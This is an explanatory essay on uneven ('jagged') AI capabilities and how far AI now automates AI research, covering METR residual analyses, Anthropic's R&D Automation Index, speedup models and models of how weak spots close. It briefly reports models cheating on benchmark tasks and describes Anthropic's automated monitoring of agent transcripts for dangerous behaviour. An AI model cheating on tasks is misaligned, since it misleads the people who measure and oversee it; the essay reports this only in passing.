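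GPT-5.4 graded each task from inside its software environment, with the same tools as a model attempting it. It marked about 25 factors as present or absent, such as whether a model can easily check its own score, whether the task resembles what companies probably train on, and whether it needs new ideas. For each task, the researcher calculated each model's residual, the difference between its actual success rate and the rate its curve predicted. The researcher then averaged the residuals over four models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and tested whether any factor was associated with unusually good results.

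Almost none of the factors tested had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. The three that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one of those effects went in the opposite direction. The exception was whether a model could solve the task by combining approaches it would already have met, and that effect was barely significant, on one of three statistical measures.

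The researcher still believes that models are much stronger on some kinds of task, and gives several reasons why the method might have missed the cause:

- METR's suite contains only software tasks that a computer can mark. The contrast may be much larger between these and other kinds of work.
- Some factors had vague definitions, and a yes-or-no answer discards information. GPT-5.4 also had no model solutions to help it judge how much original thinking a task needed.
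- The residuals are noisy. METR's human timings are imperfect, some tasks depend on websites that change, and a model that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have done honestly.
- Several factors may matter at once and be tangled together.

The narrow range of tasks is probably the most important of these for Karpathy's theory. A study of professional basketball players would find that height is a poor predictor of scoring, because nearly all of them are tall. Likewise, a suite of only automatically marked tasks can't show how much harder work is for models when nobody can mark it. The null result does count against the narrower claim that ease of checking explains which software tasks are easy for models.

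The researcher speculates that models do best on tasks close to their training data and on tasks where they can improve a solution in small steps.

### Which gaps would targeted work remove?

Missing tools and memory are the easiest problems to fix because they need only ordinary software engineering. Gaps in training data are the next easiest, provided that someone can produce right answers cheaply, as with clock faces, jigsaws and nearly finished puzzles. Companies already know how to fill these gaps, and the main difficulty is noticing each one and deciding that it is worth the money.

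The car-wash failure is harder to classify. Prompts barely helped, and training on the question itself risks teaching the wrong lesson. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the human raters on Li and colleagues' pairs, and as far as outsiders know, its training used no radically new method. This suggests that models can learn to weigh hidden requirements properly with current methods, even if many haven't yet.

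Skills that can't be checked quickly are the most likely to need new methods. Human judges can compare two essays, but they are slower and more expensive than a test that runs in seconds. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy calls reinforcement learning terrible, though better than the alternatives, and argues that models can't yet learn the way people do. He considers the remaining problems hard but solvable.

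The forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes how models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini failed a series of simple problems, including a sliding puzzle. Its author is certain that training on those problems would fix every failure, but he doubts that this kind of model can handle truly new problems, because all its other training hadn't already prevented the failures. The models he tested are now far behind the best, and GPT-6 Astra's success at games without instructions is evidence against the strongest version of his claim. But his distinction between fixing known failures and handling new problems is still useful. If a repair also improves performance on related tasks that nobody trained for, the model has learned something general. Otherwise, the company will have to find and repair the next weak spot separately.

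## Which parts of AI research do models still do badly?

An AI researcher chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs and debugs it, interprets the results and decides what to do next. If models are good mainly at tasks that can be trained with verifiable rewards, they should be strongest at writing, running and debugging code, and weakest at choosing the question and deciding what to do next.

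Most of the evidence comes from AI companies. They can see how their own researchers work, but they have reasons to present their models favourably and to keep details from competitors.

### How much of the work does Claude lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Anthropic rates the work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for automation level. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describe four of the levels:

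| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People work without AI |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, with no person involved |

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude collaborated on roughly another two-thirds. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

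A task at the "leads" level is close to its automation threshold but hasn't crossed it, because a person still writes the prompt and supervises. AL5 is demanding because the system must find the problem as well as solve it. A model could write and run every experiment without a mistake and still be at AL4 if people chose the experiments.

The exact percentages are uncertain because Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. The ratings may overstate AI's contribution or miss decisions that researchers made in conversation and never wrote down. Rating errors probably can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but they could easily move the 26% up or down. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which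 might let them check the ratings.

An overall percentage also can't show which tasks Claude leads. For that, we need evidence about the separate parts of research.

### Writing, running and checking code

Coding is the most automated part of AI research. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its shared codebase. It also reports that the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

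Models have also become good at getting other people's experiments to run. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. CORE-Bench is a good test of running and debugging code, but the paper already contains the question, the experimental design and the right answer.

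The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which describes this as a case of Amdahl's law. Reviewers need time to understand a change well enough to notice what is wrong with it, however quickly it was written, and AI gives them more changes to read.

Companies can automate some checking too. In August, around 30,000 AI agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves) were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of their work each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. But this system is for detecting dangerous behaviour, not for deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion. People can easily miss mistakes in well-written AI work, as the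 graders in the consulting experiment did.

### Whole research projects

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in.

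So agents finished fewer than half of these tasks without help, even if we ignore the tasks that failed. Stepping in may take only a few minutes, so the person could still save most of a day, but someone has to follow the work closely enough to know when to step in.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results as showing that the 80% time horizon on its real research tasks stayed flat. This horizon is the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. If he is right, newer models weren't reliably completing longer research tasks, even if they could complete longer ones half the time. This is one person's reading of one company's data, but it is the kind of result we would expect if the last research tasks are slow to automate.

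*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) is a more direct test. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions associated with NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the two case studies gave a similar result.

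Because the questions were unpublished, the agents probably couldn't have learned the answers in training. The judges knew the subject better than almost anyone else, though people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please when someone answers it differently. Two case studies are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, the cases show that agents can complete every step of a project without producing research that specialists accept.

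### Choosing questions and abandoning dead ends

Anthropic has also compared models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research session. According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's June essay, the best model's choice beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, beat it 64% of the time by April 2026.

Models may already be better than people at some small research decisions, at least by Anthropic's own measurement. These decisions came up in sessions where someone had already chosen the question. The same summary reports that people were still better at choosing which problems matter and at recognising when an approach is a dead end.

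Karpathy's account of verifiable rewards would explain the difference, though Anthropic's comparison doesn't test it. Researchers often find out the same day that they picked the wrong next step, but may not find out for a year that they picked the wrong problem.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Kirgis and colleagues broadly agree about where the weak spots are. In April 2026, the document that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview stated that AI was speeding up "engineering execution rather than research judgment", as quoted by Kwa. OpenAI keeps its research priorities in human hands. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested managed the engineering but not a result that the original researchers would accept. Together, these sources point to three weak spots:

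- choosing which questions are worth the effort
- recognising that an approach has failed
- judging whether a finished result is sound and worth having

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it comes from researchers describing the value of their own judgement, and they may overrate the part of the job they find most interesting. Merged code is also easier to count than research questions are to score, so a model could get better at choosing questions without anyone noticing. How well models design experiments is especially uncertain, since these sources hardly measure it separately from the tasks around it.

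### What eight times as much code implies

The next question is how much these weak spots slow the whole process. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to use the eightfold rise in merged code to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become. Kwa stresses that the conclusion is his own, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

He divides a researcher's job into coding and everything else, and assumes that each took half of the time before AI. Let *M* be the growth in code output and β the share of time that went to coding. The simplest standard model in economics, called Cobb-Douglas, multiplies the two kinds of work together, each raised to the power of its share. If AI gives no help with anything except code, the speedup *U* of the researcher is

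U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

A speedup of 2.8 means that AI helps as much as if it made the researcher 2.8 times faster at everything. The speedup is much less than eight because coding is only half of the job.

This model makes a particular assumption about how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work. The two could be complements, like left and right shoes, so that more code is nearly useless without more thinking to go with it. They could also be substitutes, like butter and margarine. A researcher might, for example, run twenty quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa therefore uses a more general model with a number σ that is low for complements and high for substitutes. If *g* is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, then

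U = (β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

We know *M* is 8, so we can choose a value of σ and solve for the other two numbers. At σ = 1, the general model becomes the simple one.

| Code and other work are | σ | Speedup of an hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speedup of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complements | 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| neither | 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
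| substitutes | 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| close substitutes | 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The answer is nearly the same whether code and other research work are complements or substitutes, but researchers spend their time very differently in the two cases. If the two are complements, researchers shift time from coding to the other work, which is the bottleneck. To produce eight times as much code, they then need AI to make them extremely fast at coding, which frees up a lot of time for everything else. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so AI needs to make them only about four times faster to produce the same amount of code.

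In this model, coding and other research work can't be strict complements (σ = 0). If every piece of code needed a matching amount of other work, even instant coding would only let researchers spend all their time on the other half of the job. They would get twice as much done and write twice as much code, not eight times as much. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when AI speeds up half the work. So if the extra code is real and useful, Anthropic's researchers have already got past that limit by using quickly written code to replace some of the work that AI doesn't speed up.

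Most of the argument depends on that "if", because the eightfold figure counts lines of code, and AI may write more lines than people do for the same purpose. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten software developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. When Kwa combines this with a version of the model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, he gets a speedup of 1.84 to 2.08.

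Researchers may also write code that they would never have bothered with before, such as a web page for viewing experiments, because it is fun or because the company notices how much code people write. Some of the code also probably goes into Anthropic's products, where it may earn money without advancing research. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what is left after removing the excess is almost worthless, the real growth is about 2.7-fold and the simple formula gives a speedup of only 1.6.

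Kwa considers effects that large unlikely. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it. He doesn't think newer models are much wordier, so he attributes most of the later rise to real output. He also assumed that AI gives no help outside coding. If it made the other half of the job 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Overall, he guesses that coding agents alone make researchers about 2.5 times faster.

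Making researchers faster speeds up AI research by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: if computing power stays the same, the speedup of research is the speedup of labour to the power 0.55. Researchers who are 2.8 times faster would then speed up research by about 1.8 times. Doubling the speed of research would take researchers who are about 3.5 times faster, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of coding.

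### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR later spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's progress using the company's internal data, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included test scores for unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers, amounts of code and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees.

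METR mainly concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR based the public part of its case mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

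METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that it didn't come from the company scaling up training compute faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, puts AI's tentative share at about 80%, with other factors probably playing a larger role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The staff's account fits the automation index, on which Claude collaborates on far more of the work than it leads.

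The finding most relevant to the last tasks is that METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. The finding also concerns only whether progress will continue, so it doesn't show that people are no longer needed. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

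Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

Public estimates of the acceleration vary with the method and the models included. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. An earlier estimate of 1.7, from the document published with Claude Haiku 5.5, left out the newest unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

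Infobae also lists reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress, which would make the estimate too low.

The index covers only easily checked tasks, so it doesn't measure whether models are getting better at choosing research questions. But somebody had to choose good questions for the research that raised the index. If human judgement had kept the whole process at its old speed, the scores would not have started rising faster. So far, then, progress has sped up a lot despite models' weak spots in research judgement.

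Better measurements of the models themselves may not settle the matter soon. Two weeks after the assessment, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Why staff surveys don't settle it

Anthropic's researchers give much higher figures for their own speedup. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, according to gentic.news. By October, users of the best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive, double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

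METR treats the October figure as very weak evidence because people answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detail in its questions. The trial with software developers also shows that people can be badly wrong about their own speed. As Kwa recounts, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Unlike Anthropic's staff, they had little experience with AI tools, and the tools were much weaker than today's, so the error may not be in the same direction now.

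### How much human work could be left?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, the tasks it doesn't speed up must be fairly small. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's estimate and works out how much faster researchers would have to be. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version.

A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power its developers train it with and how efficiently they use that power. AI mainly speeds up improvements in efficiency. Suppose computing power and efficiency each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. To raise the total from two units to four while computing power grows as before, efficiency has to contribute three units, which means improving three times as fast. Cotra's range is two to three times because both the size of the acceleration and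 AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding these improvements takes experiments as well as people. If experiments and labour matter equally, and computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the labour speedup must be the square of the speedup in efficiency gains, which gives a range of four to nine. Cotra thinks the figure today might be about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and researchers need more and more help to keep up the pace. Her estimate is close to the 12 that staff reported, but she calls it very uncertain.

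We can use Amdahl's law to turn this into a rough limit on the remaining work. If researchers are four times faster overall, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up at all took at most a quarter of their original working time. If they are nine times faster, the limit is a ninth. The share could be larger if researchers have replaced some slow work with fast work, as Kwa's model allows. The limit would also rise to about a third if METR's lower figure of 1.4 is right, because the same steps would then make researchers only about three times faster.

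Cotra's figures are well above Kwa's estimate of 2.5, but his is for the spring and hers are for the autumn. By October Anthropic's staff had several stronger internal models, so part of the difference may be real progress. Kwa also counted only coding agents and assumed no help with anything else. If both are right, then within a few months AI must have started to speed up a lot of work besides coding, perhaps including some of the research judgement that Anthropic had described as lagging behind in April. Otherwise, at least one of the calculations is wrong, and most of the evidence that might show which one is redacted.

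Anthropic and METR also differ slightly on how far AI has sped up research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. Cotra describes this as progress reaching twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it may reach this threshold imminently, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress and of where it stands against the policy.

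## Does a persistently uneven profile imply a slow finish?

Persistent unevenness alone isn't enough to support the argument for a slow finish, which concludes that people will have to keep doing the last research tasks for a long time. AI models could stay as uneven as they are now while getting better at everything. The timing also depends on how weak spots close, and simple models of that process give very different answers. The numbers in these simple models are illustrations, not estimates, chosen to show which assumptions produce a slow finish.

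### Spread and distance

In the example from Morris and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average at mathematics and 1.02 below it at visual puzzles, a spread of 1.50. If a later model scored three standard deviations higher on both tests, at +4.99 and +1.98, its spread would still be 1.50, leaving aside the jaggedness index's cap at 3. It would be just as uneven, but it would beat about 98% of people even on its worse test.

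Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing) discusses a popular version of this point, a picture by the writer Tomas Pueyo in which human abilities stay mostly fixed while AI's grow quickly. In that picture, AI's relative weaknesses hardly matter if it still ends up better than any person in those areas. Mollick objects that AI could become superhuman in many areas without ever covering everything people do. His main example is memory. Language models don't permanently learn from new tasks, and researchers who mapped AI abilities found very little improvement in memory while reading, mathematics and reasoning improved rapidly.

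Pueyo and Mollick disagree about growth rates, not about whether today's profile is jagged. If task *i* has a current score *z_i*, an automation threshold *θ_i* and a yearly gain *g_i*, the time until AI can do everything that research needs is

T = the largest value of (θ_i − z_i) / g_i among the needed tasks

If average human performance is good enough and the puzzle score rises by one standard deviation a year, it reaches its threshold in about a year. At a quarter of a standard deviation a year, it takes about four years. The mathematics score doesn't affect these times because it is already past its threshold. Raising it to +6 would make the model much more jagged but wouldn't delay the finish.

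A small spread doesn't imply a quick finish either. A model that scored +2 on 99 tasks and −2 on one would have a spread of only 0.4, but people would still have to do that one task if it were necessary for research.

Measuring how far a system falls short of a task therefore requires knowing what the task demands. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes rating tasks by the levels of memory, perception, reasoning and similar functions they need, and comparing these with the levels an AI system or a person has. This could show which of a system's abilities fall short and by how much, which a single number for unevenness can't.

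### Three ways to close a hundred weak spots

Imagine that 100 tasks in AI research are still below their automation thresholds.

**Independent closing.** Suppose each weak spot needs its own fix, and the fixes have nothing to do with one another. Each spot closes at a rate of one a year, meaning that it takes a year on average, but some take a few weeks and others several years. When *r* spots are open, the average wait for the next one to close is 1/*r* years. The average time to close all of them is

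1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 5.2 years

Half of the 100 weak spots are closed after about 0.7 years, but the last ten take 2.9 years, including a year for the final one. The finish is slow even though no weak spot is harder than any other, because with 100 separate waits, a few are bound to be long. Starting with 200 weak spots instead of 100 would add only about 0.7 years to the total.

The finish is much slower if some weak spots are harder to close than others. If ten of the 100 close at a fifth of the speed of the others, closing all of them takes nearly 15 years on average. This is probably the best argument for expecting the last tasks to take a long time, because those tasks seem likely to be the hard ones.

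Companies can move people and computing power from weak spots that have closed to those still open. Suppose total effort stays fixed and is enough to close 100 spots a year, which is also the starting pace when spots close independently. The last ten then get as much total effort as all 100 did at the start, so all 100 close in about a year and the last ten take a tenth of that time.

Mollick argues that AI companies behave this way, concentrating on whatever is holding their systems back, as they did with mathematics. He calls such an obstacle a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the development of electrical systems often stalled on one technical or social problem. For example, models could summarise a book well, but they had to write code to turn the summary into slides, and the slides were dull. That obstacle largely disappeared when Google's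 image generator Nano Banana Pro became good enough to draw each slide as a picture. Ide and Talamàs (2026) likewise write in *The Turing Valley* that developers increasingly try to remove AI's jaggedness by aiming for consistently high performance across domains.

But extra effort rarely pays off in full. If it did, the last weak spot would get 100 times its original share of effort and close in under four days, which is less time than it takes to train a large model. To allow for diminishing returns, suppose that *k* times the effort closes a spot *k*^*a* times as fast. When *r* spots are open, each gets 100/*r* times its original effort, so the average time to close all of them is

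T = the sum, from r = 1 to 100, of 1 / (r × (100/r)^a)

With *a* = 1, extra effort is fully effective and *T* is one year. With *a* = 0, extra effort achieves nothing and *T* is 5.2 years, the same as for independent closing. At *a* = 0.5, closing everything takes 1.9 years and the last ten take half a year. That value is close to the exponent of 0.55 in the rule of thumb Kwa used for how research speeds up with extra labour, though closing a particular weak spot may follow a different rule.

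**One general capability.** Weak spots might also close because models become more capable overall. Suppose a single index measures capability, and each task has a threshold on it. The thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation *s* of 10 points, and the index rises by *g* = 15 points a year. The time to get from one automated share to another is

t = s × (z₂ − z₁) / g

Here *z₁* and *z₂* are the points on a standard bell curve with those shares of the area below them, 0 for 50% and 2.33 for 99%. Going from 50% to 99% automated therefore takes 10 × 2.33 / 15, or about 1.6 years. If the index grew twice as fast, it would take 0.8 years.

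The table compares the models for 100 weak spots. For the general capability, closing the last weak spot takes slightly longer than reaching 99%, because the hardest of 100 tasks is on average about 25 points above the middle.

| How weak spots close | From half closed to all closed | The last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4.5 years | 2.9 years |
| Moving effort, full returns | 0.5 years | 0.1 years |
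| Moving effort, diminishing returns (*a* = 0.5) | 1.3 years | 0.5 years |
| One general capability | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |

The differences between the rows come from the assumptions about how gaps close. The same jagged profile today fits all four.

### How far apart are the thresholds?

In the general-capability model, the length of the finish depends on the ratio of *s* to *g*. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate something similar. His index is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. His distance is how much more effective compute developers need for AI that can do all cognitive tasks than for AI that can do 20% of them.

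Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, but he thought anything from one to eight factors was plausible. He estimated that human investment alone would drive progress at an average of about half a factor of ten a year, which gives eight years. A more careful simulation with extra bottlenecks gave 12 years. Including AI's own contribution to research cut this to about five.

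Jaggedness is his main reason for thinking the distance might be large. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a shorter post about the report, he argues that AI's strengths may let it do 20% of tasks long before it can do all of them. His example is that language models seemed likely to solve some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training compute than others. He also points out that most of the evidence for a small distance, such as comparisons between chimpanzees and people, rests on a one-dimensional view of intelligence and so doesn't account for jaggedness.

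An uneven profile can imply a slow finish if it reflects widely spaced thresholds. In the illustration, doubling *s* from 10 to 20 points doubles the time it takes to go from 50% to 99%. But today's profile is only indirect evidence about *s*. It shows how far apart tasks are now, including many that research doesn't need, and gives little information about how much more capability the hardest needed task requires.

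Growth may also speed up as the automated share rises. Davidson used to worry that AI might do 90% of tasks but not the final 10%, which would limit its impact. He came to think that automating 90% would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that the rest would follow before long. To add this feedback to the illustration, suppose the index rises 15 points a year when half of the tasks are automated, AI does its share 100 times faster than people, and the pace of progress grows with the 0.55 power of the speedup from Amdahl's law. Getting from 50% to 99% then takes about 0.8 years instead of 1.6.

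Weak spots may also share a few causes, a case between each closing independently and all depending on a single capability. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) presumes that a set of missing abilities underlies jagged intelligence, including common sense, updating one's knowledge, producing new explanations and monitoring one's own thinking. If five such abilities caused 20 weak spots each, and each ability arrived independently at a rate of one a year, all 100 weak spots would close after 2.3 years on average, with the last 20 closing together. However, a missing ability might be much harder to supply than a single skill, and the link between these abilities and the weak spots is still only presumed.

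### How holes survive while the average improves

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, explains why users might keep running into failures however much models improve. Gans places tasks along a line. At scattered points on the line, the AI model knows the right answer. Everywhere else, it has to estimate the answer from the nearest known points on either side. The true answer wanders randomly from task to task, so estimates get worse further from a known point. For a task at distance *a* from the known point on its left and *b* from the one on its right, the expected squared error is

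error = ab / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and greatest in the middle of a gap.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose planks sag between its pylons. If half of the spans are two metres long and half are eight, the average span is five metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres over the walk. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In the same way, a user's tasks fall into a model's large gaps more often than you would expect from counting the gaps. When known points are scattered completely at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap, and the expected error is double what you would calculate from the average gap.

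Scaling up the model adds more known points. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to one and four metres and halves every error, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the long spans. Gans proves that when the points are scattered at random, the standard deviation of the gap lengths equals their average, however many points there are. He suggests this helps explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores rise.

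This result is about relative unevenness, but whether people need to do a task depends on how large the error is compared with what they can tolerate. Gans's formula for the share of tasks within tolerance shows how much these two measures can differ. The table starts where the average error equals the tolerance.

| Density of known points | Standard deviation of gaps divided by their average | Share of tasks with too much error |
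|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 1 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.007% |

Even in a model designed to produce lasting jaggedness, the failures that matter disappear quickly. After three doublings, the gaps are as uneven as they were at the start, but only about one task in 14,000 is beyond tolerance.

Two things could slow this down in practice. Gans assumes that known points are equally likely everywhere, but notes that hard regions can persist at large scale where coverage is thinner. Research judgement could be such a region if training adds few examples of it. The error that users accept also depends on the stakes, and it needs to be low for tasks that nobody will check. Halving it cancels out one doubling of density.

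Gans also calculates that when a company adds a point of knowledge in the middle of a gap, the reduction in users' average error is proportional to the square of the gap's length. Splitting a gap that is four times as long therefore helps 16 times as much, which favours moving effort to the largest gaps. But a benchmark that counts every gap equally gives the same credit for splitting a long gap as a short one, so a company that follows its benchmark scores may not put its effort where users need it.

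Gans treats reasoning as an extra, imperfect clue about the answer. It barely changes errors near known points, but no error can exceed the clue's own, however wide the gap between known points. He calls the result "jagged but capped". If the cap is below the tolerance, reasoning makes AI usable on every task, though its profile stays uneven.

### Why users don't see the holes

In Gans's model, a user sees an AI's average score but not its error on the task at hand, so they have to learn from experience where the AI is reliable. From each trial, they learn only about similar tasks. A few trials teach them a lot about a narrow, repetitive job, but they need far more to find the gaps in open-ended work, where tasks differ in many ways at once. Gans's theorem sets a ceiling on the uncertainty left after a given number of trials, which means a systematic user learns at least that fast. Gans calls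 this a "speed limit" on learning, but the theorem doesn't rule out faster learning.

People who have to be careful face a further problem, which Gans calls an abstention trap. They stop giving an AI the tasks it has failed and keep avoiding those tasks when a better AI arrives, so they never find out that it can do them. In Gans's model, improvements far from anything users try don't change what they do until somebody experiments.

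This could make the residual tail look longer than it is. Researchers might keep doing a task for months after a model could have taken it over, and anyone counting the tasks people still do would record a weakness the model no longer has. AI companies probably have this problem less than most users do, since they test every new model on their own work. Opaque failures can also lengthen the tail itself, because people then have to check everything.

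### When the list of tasks changes

The closing models assume a fixed list of tasks, but companies can change how they organise work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps. A firm can group some steps into larger tasks for AI and leave the others to people. Suppose AI can do eight steps of a ten-step project but not the third or the seventh. AI has to stop twice while a person works. If both human steps can move to the start, AI can do the rest in a single run, so the same weakness causes less delay.

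Users can also avoid a weak spot by changing the task. Gans counts rewriting a request, splitting it up, adding context or switching tools as ways to move work into a region where the model is reliable. Davidson's measure also allows for this, since he counts AI as "readily" able to do a task if organisations could profitably adapt their workflows to it within a year.

Mollick's example of medical reviews shows how little work can be left for people. Cochrane reviews combine many medical studies to establish what the evidence supports. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 of them in two days. They estimated that this would have taken about 12 years of work by traditional methods. The AI couldn't open supplementary files or email study authors for unpublished data. These limitations caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to handle the unusual cases. Weaknesses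 like these could last for years without slowing the work much, as long as the person can deal with those cases quickly.

Automation can also create new work for people, such as checking AI output. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that before AI takes over a task, it must be able to produce the output cheaply and a person must be able to check that output affordably. Checking becomes very expensive when the consequences take a long time to appear, as they do when choosing a research direction. Firms then have an incentive to use AI even where they can't afford to check its output. People's work on the last research tasks might therefore end early because companies stop checking, even though the output still needs it.

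To see how much new tasks matter, suppose that each weak spot that closes has a chance *p* of creating a new task for people. Under independent closing or moving effort, the average finishing time grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − p)

If half of the closures create a new task, the time doubles, and if nine in ten do, it grows tenfold. Mollick writes that every advance so far has left more edges where people are needed. If that always held, *p* would be at least 1 and people would never run out of tasks. But the new tasks may take much less time than the old ones, as in the medical reviews.

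Research may also need the best people instead of average ones, which would raise the thresholds and lengthen the wait even if the model's profile stayed the same. On the scale that Morris and colleagues use, someone at the 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above average, and someone at the 99.9th is 3.1. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's puzzle score rose by one standard deviation a year, it would take one year to reach the average person but about four to reach the 99.9th percentile.

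In their job-task study, Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern in real work. The rate at which AI failed to give a better answer than an average worker halved every 3.2 to 4.5 years, more slowly than the rate at which it failed to give one just good enough to use. They project that by 2030 AI will meet the higher standard 78% to 91% of the time, six to ten points below their forecast for the lower one.

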